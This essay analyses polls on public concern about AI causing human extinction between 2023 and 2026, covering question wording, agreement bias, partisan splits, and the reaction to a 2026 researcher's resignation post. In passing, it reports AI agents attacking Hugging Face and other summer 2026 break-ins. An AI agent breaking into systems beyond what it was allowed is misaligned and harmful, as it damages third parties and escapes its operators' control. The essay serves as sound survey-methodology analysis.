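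Respect can break down even among people who agree about the danger. In the comments on Soares's post on courage, an argument about whether to call AI company employees evil led to comparisons with Adolf Eichmann. An alignment researcher at OpenAI replied that he took the risk very seriously, had already ordered Soares's book and was happy to talk to people with other opinions, but would not accept Nazi comparisons. Another commenter suggested a comparison with Thomas Midgley instead, who insisted that his leaded gasoline was safe despite being shown evidence that it wasn't.

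## What polls show as extinction warnings spread

Most people encounter warnings that AI could cause extinction in headlines and posts, not in debates with specialists, and pollsters occasionally ask for their opinion. These warnings became far more common between 2023 and 2026, so polls from those years might show whether the public came to share the concern.

Our World in Data, a research website, points out that changes in public opinion on AI are hard to track because most surveys cover only a single point in time. A high figure from 2026 can't show a rise unless a pollster had asked similar people the same question before.

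### Questions that pollsters repeated

In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were "that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. YouGov repeated the question that November. MarketingProfs, a trade publication, reports the result from late 2024, and YouGov (2025) gives two more from 2025. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* has the newest figures, which compare liberals and conservatives in 2023 and September 2026.

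Other repeated questions don't mention extinction. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) tracks whether people feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) has asked about jobs, Gallup (2026) about trust in businesses, and YouGov (2026) about AI's effects on society and on people's own work.

| Question | Earlier answers | Newest answer |
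|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 46% (Apr 2023), 43% (Nov 2023), 36% (Dec 2024), 37% (Mar 2025) | 43% (June 2025) |
| The same, liberals only (YouGov) | 42% (2023) | 61% (Sept 2026) |
| The same, conservatives only (YouGov) | 45% (2023) | 44% (Sept 2026) |
| AI's effects on society will be negative (YouGov) | 34% (Dec 2024), 40% (Mar 2025), 47% (June 2025) | 46% (Apr 2026) |
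| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew Research Center) | 37% (2021), 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025) | 52% (June 2026) |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years (Pew Research Center) | 64% (2024) | 71% (June 2026) |
| AI will reduce job opportunities (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 56% (Apr 2025) | 70% (Mar 2026) |
| Workers concerned about losing their own job, hours or pay to AI (YouGov) | 35% (July 2023), 34% (Aug 2024), 35% (June 2025) | 36% (Apr 2026) |
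| Trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly (Gallup) | 31% (2025) | 27% (2026) |

Concern about extinction fell by 10 points between April 2023 and the end of 2024. AI improved a great deal in that time and campaigners kept warning about it, so neither progress nor warnings automatically raise concern. Part of the fall may be due to question order, because in April 2023 the extinction question came last in a three-question poll and the first two may have influenced the answers.

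The rise from 37% to 43% in the spring of 2025 came before Yudkowsky and Soares published their book, and it may be partly noise. YouGov's June poll had a margin of error of about 4 points. If the March poll had the same margin, the margin of error for the change between the two is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points, just under the 6-point rise.

In Pew's polls, the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI rose 14 points between 2022 and 2023 and has hardly changed since. Between 2023 and June 2026, though, it fell from 59% to 49% among Republicans and rose from 46% to 56% among Democrats. The change came mostly from liberal Democrats, among whom concern rose from 45% to 63%, and conservative Republicans, among whom it fell 14 points.

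YouGov found a similar split on extinction, with liberals' concern rising by 19 points while conservatives' did not change. Both groups lived through the same advances in AI and could hear the same warnings. The biggest one-year change in Pew's gap between the parties, 10 points, came between its 2024 and 2025 surveys, a period in which Donald Trump returned to the White House. People may worry less about a technology when their own side is in charge of it. But that explanation also relies on timing, and liberals may instead have heard more about the danger or had more trust in the people warning them.

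### How the question changes the answer

Kestin and Soares compared their Harvard audience with 1,001 American voters whom YouGov polled in July 2023 for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group. Of those voters, 70% agreed with the CAIS statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A year later, when Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, only 9% mentioned AI.

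Most of the gap between the two polls probably comes from differences in their questions, though they were also run in different countries and years. Rethink Priorities (2023) got a similarly wide range of answers from 2,444 Americans in a single survey.

| What the pollster asked | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do you agree with the CAIS sentence? | US voters, July 2023 | 70% |
| The same | Harvard undergraduates, 2024 | About 40% |
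| How concerned are you that AI will end the human race? | US adults, April 2023 | 46% very or somewhat |
| How much do you worry about AI's negative effects in daily life? | US adults, April 2023 | 28% a fair amount or more |
| How likely is extinction from AI within 50 years? | US adults, April 2023 | 22% moderately likely or more |
| The same, within 10 years | US adults, April 2023 | 9% moderately likely or more |
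| Choose up to three likely causes of extinction from a list | British adults, 2023 | 17% chose AI |
| Name three likely causes without a list | British adults, 2024 | 9% named AI |
| Choose the single most likely cause from a list | US adults, April 2023 | 4% chose AI |

One reason the CAIS sentence does so well is agreement bias, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, out of politeness or because agreeing takes less thought. Suppose a fifth of people agree with anything and the rest answer sincerely. If s is the share of sincere people who support the statement, then:

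0.2 + 0.8 × s = 0.70, so s = 62.5%

If the pollster had read out the opposite statement, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should *not* be a global priority, half of the respondents would have agreed with that too (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5). Pollsters can detect this agreement bias by giving each version to a random half of the sample. But bias on this scale accounts for less than 8 of the 70 points, so it explains little of the difference between 70% and 9%.

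Agreeing with the sentence also commits a respondent to very little, because it gives no probability. And agreement depends heavily on who is polled. The Harvard undergraduates agreed far less often than American voters, while 93% of the people who came to Soares's talk agreed before he spoke.

The word "concerned" is ambiguous. Rethink Priorities suggests people may use it to report how likely they think extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel about it. A person who thinks extinction is very unlikely but terrible could truthfully give any answer from "not at all" to "very". The question's time frame also matters. In 2023, 44% of respondents told YouGov that AI was very or somewhat likely to cause extinction, but the question set no date, so some of them may have been thinking of the distant future.

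The two British polls also differ in how many causes people gave. Nearly everyone who wrote their own answers gave three, while those who chose from YouGov's list seem to have picked about two on average. The extra answers should have made every cause's share higher when people wrote their own. Climate change's share was higher, at 58% compared with 38% from the list, but AI's was nearly halved. Rethink Priorities guesses that people may not think of AI until someone suggests it, or that they may think of it but feel silly writing it down, whereas seeing it on a list reassures them that it is an acceptable answer.

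### Concern is not salience

A politician can't tell from a high level of concern how many votes depend on the issue. In April 2023, nearly half of Americans told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending humanity, but at least four other possible causes of extinction concerned more people. In a later YouGov poll of several Western countries, only 9 to 16% put AI among the three most likely causes, while 53 to 65% chose nuclear war. These questions compare AI only with other ways humanity could end. A question about which problems the country should deal with first would also include prices, health care and crime.

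A commenter on *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* draws a parallel with climate change. More than half of young people in one survey thought humanity was doomed, yet Europe's green parties weren't seeing a surge in support. Young people might have had other reasons not to vote green, such as disliking the parties' economic policies, but the example shows that a frightening belief can be only weakly connected to how people vote.

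An issue can also suddenly matter more to voters while their opinions on it stay the same. Discussing a June 2026 voter poll published by The Argument, Lakshya Jain recalled that ending *Roe v. Wade*, which had protected abortion rights in the United States, was unpopular, but that polls didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make AI matter to voters in the same way. By September, Pew was calling AI an issue in the midterm elections, though the candidates were arguing about data centers, regulation and jobs.

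### Coxon's resignation

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. In a post on X, he warned of human extinction and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that the post drew more than 110 million views. X can count the same person several times, so fewer people than that saw it, but probably few warnings about AI have reached as many.

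The post became much more controversial when Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment research, publicly backed it. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Many people saw this as either a terrible public-relations mistake or fear marketing. Anthropic was due to go public weeks later at a valuation of up to $2 trillion.

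Hubinger's claim was much weaker than the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He said that AI "could" kill everyone and put the chance above 10%, which leaves the question open. Axios suggests that a p(doom) of 10% may be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside an AI company, but that people elsewhere heard it as a safety alarm. So a moderate number from an insider can be very alarming. We can't tell from this episode whether a higher number would have alarmed people more, or whether anyone would have noticed the same words from an outsider.

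Company heads responded within days. On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and cooperation between governments. In January, he had called substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed that the time had come to pace development. Kommersant's *Politico* adds that Altman said OpenAI wouldn't sell shares to the public in 2026 because of safety concerns. It also notes that an agreement between rival companies to slow down could look like illegal collusion under American antitrust law.

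Politicians were more divided. Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence and arranged a briefing for senators. He also headlined a forum in Washington with Steve Bannon, a far-right former adviser to Trump, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Senator Chris Van Hollen called for mandatory safeguards and testing. Trump rejected a ban because he thought the United States should lead the AI race. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report, says he announced plans for an "AI force" on 19 September. It also says that European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen was more cautious and announced talks with the leading AI companies.

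### What people said afterwards

From 13 to 15 September, the London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico. Of these, 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, a total of 63%. The total was 61% among people who voted for Trump in 2024 and 72% on the left. Public First asked the same question in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. Across the six countries, between 55% and 65% chose one of these three answers, but an average of only 12% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

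Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival".

Both figures are far above the 43% that YouGov found in June 2025, but they come from questions that are easier to agree with. "Moderate risk" might mean a 5% chance to one person and 40% to another. "Could potentially threaten" covers both real dangers and remote possibilities, and a threat to survival need not end in extinction. Americans had given similar answers to similar wording long before Coxon resigned. In August 2023, WIOD's *Poll* (2023), a radio station's summary of a YouGov survey, reported that 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. That question asked about belief and Quinnipiac's asked about concern,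 so comparing them doesn't show a decline, but a headline figure of nearly three-quarters isn't evidence of a rise either.

Support for a pause doesn't seem to have grown. In Politico's poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks and 31% wanted it to continue. In spring 2023, Rethink Priorities found 51% in favour of a pause on some AI research and 25% against, and YouGov found 58% to 61% in favour across its versions of the question. The wordings differ here too. The 2023 questions mentioned the open letter that had called for the pause, and Rethink Priorities thinks its figure was lower than YouGov's partly because it also told people that other technology leaders disagreed.

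Many people would rather slow AI development than stop it, but a poll that offers only pausing or continuing can't record that preference. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47% of respondents wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reported the same preference in a poll of 2,051 adults taken from 16 to 18 September. Most respondents worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, but most also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China.

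Alarming poll answers about extinction therefore don't necessarily mean that people support the strongest remedy or that autonomous AI is their main fear. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents doing harm themselves.

### Four possible causes

Blunt warnings, more capable systems, the rogue-agent incidents of summer 2026 and fears about jobs could each have made Americans more worried. Each explanation fits some of the figures well and others poorly.

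The case for blunt warnings relies mostly on September 2026, when the most widely seen warning yet came just before some striking poll results. But none of the figures above compares answers to the same extinction question just before and just after Coxon's post. Quinnipiac did repeat a broader question from March. In September, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from six months earlier. The break-ins by AI agents, Coxon's post and Amodei's essay all came between the two polls. They may have changed views on extinction, but they evidently didn't change this broader judgement much.

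The incidents don't easily explain that result either. They also came too late to explain the split between the parties in Pew's figures, since Pew finished its survey on 28 June, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Most participants in Engagious's August focus groups hadn't heard of that attack. The incidents could still have made warnings easier to believe in September.

More capable systems are a slower cause and harder to rule out. They probably contributed to the jump Pew recorded between 2022 and 2023, because ChatGPT came out in late 2022. But the open letters also came out in 2023, so either could explain the jump. Steady progress can't easily explain why concern about extinction had fallen by the end of 2024, or why conservatives and liberals moved apart.

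Fears about jobs have risen most clearly. The share of Americans expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose by 14 points in less than a year, and Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports a rise from 61% to 73% in two years among people under 30. CBS found that people who expect AI to take jobs are more pessimistic about other aspects of it. Yet the share of workers who fear for their own jobs has stayed around 35% since 2023, which suggests that personal insecurity isn't driving people's views of AI.

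Other complaints about AI grew during the same period. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 64% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in education, up from 54% a year earlier. By September, about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025, and around 60% of voters wanted limits on new data centers. Axios notes that Americans were souring on AI over jobs and electricity bills long before extinction was widely debated. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* treats fear of extinction and opposition to data centers as two distinct forms of hostility to the same thing. They might reinforce each other, since someone already angry about a data center may be more willing to believe that the company behind it is dangerous.

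### Why the timing can't settle it

A simple model of public concern would add up the effects of the four causes:

concern = starting level + a × warnings + b × capability + c × incidents + d × job fears

A researcher would need to estimate a, b, c and d. Suppose concern rises by 10 points between two polls, while warnings and capability each increase by one unit and nothing else changes. The polls then show only that a + b = 10. Warnings could account for all of the rise, half of it, or none. They could also have raised concern by 15 points while better products lowered it by 5 (a = 15, b = −5).

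The causes mostly rose together between 2023 and 2026, so their effects are hard to separate. YouGov's extinction question provides only five national figures to April 2026, and more polls would help if the causes rose and fell at different times. The effects of events in September 2026 are no easier to separate, because Coxon's post, Hubinger's support for it, Amodei's essay and the forum with Sanders and Bannon all came within about two weeks.

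The causes also affect one another. More capable systems made the break-ins possible, the break-ins gave campaigners a new example, and companies with a more capable product can replace more workers. If an advance in AI leads someone to publish a warning that frightens people, both the advance and the warning caused the fear.

Comparing individuals doesn't establish cause and effect. In late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of all respondents. Learning about AI may have worried them, or worried people may have read more about it. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, found that Americans who saw greater risk in AI were more likely to support slowing or banning it, and that those who trusted AI companies were less likely to. This finding has the same limitation,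 because a person who already dislikes the companies has a reason to give the alarming answer to every question.

An experiment could have separated at least two of the causes. In the week Coxon resigned, a pollster could have shown his post to a random third of a sample, a news story about the Hugging Face attack to another third, and something unrelated to the rest, then asked everyone YouGov's question. The pollster would have had to act quickly, because once most of the people likely to care had seen the post, only those who had missed it would have been left to test.
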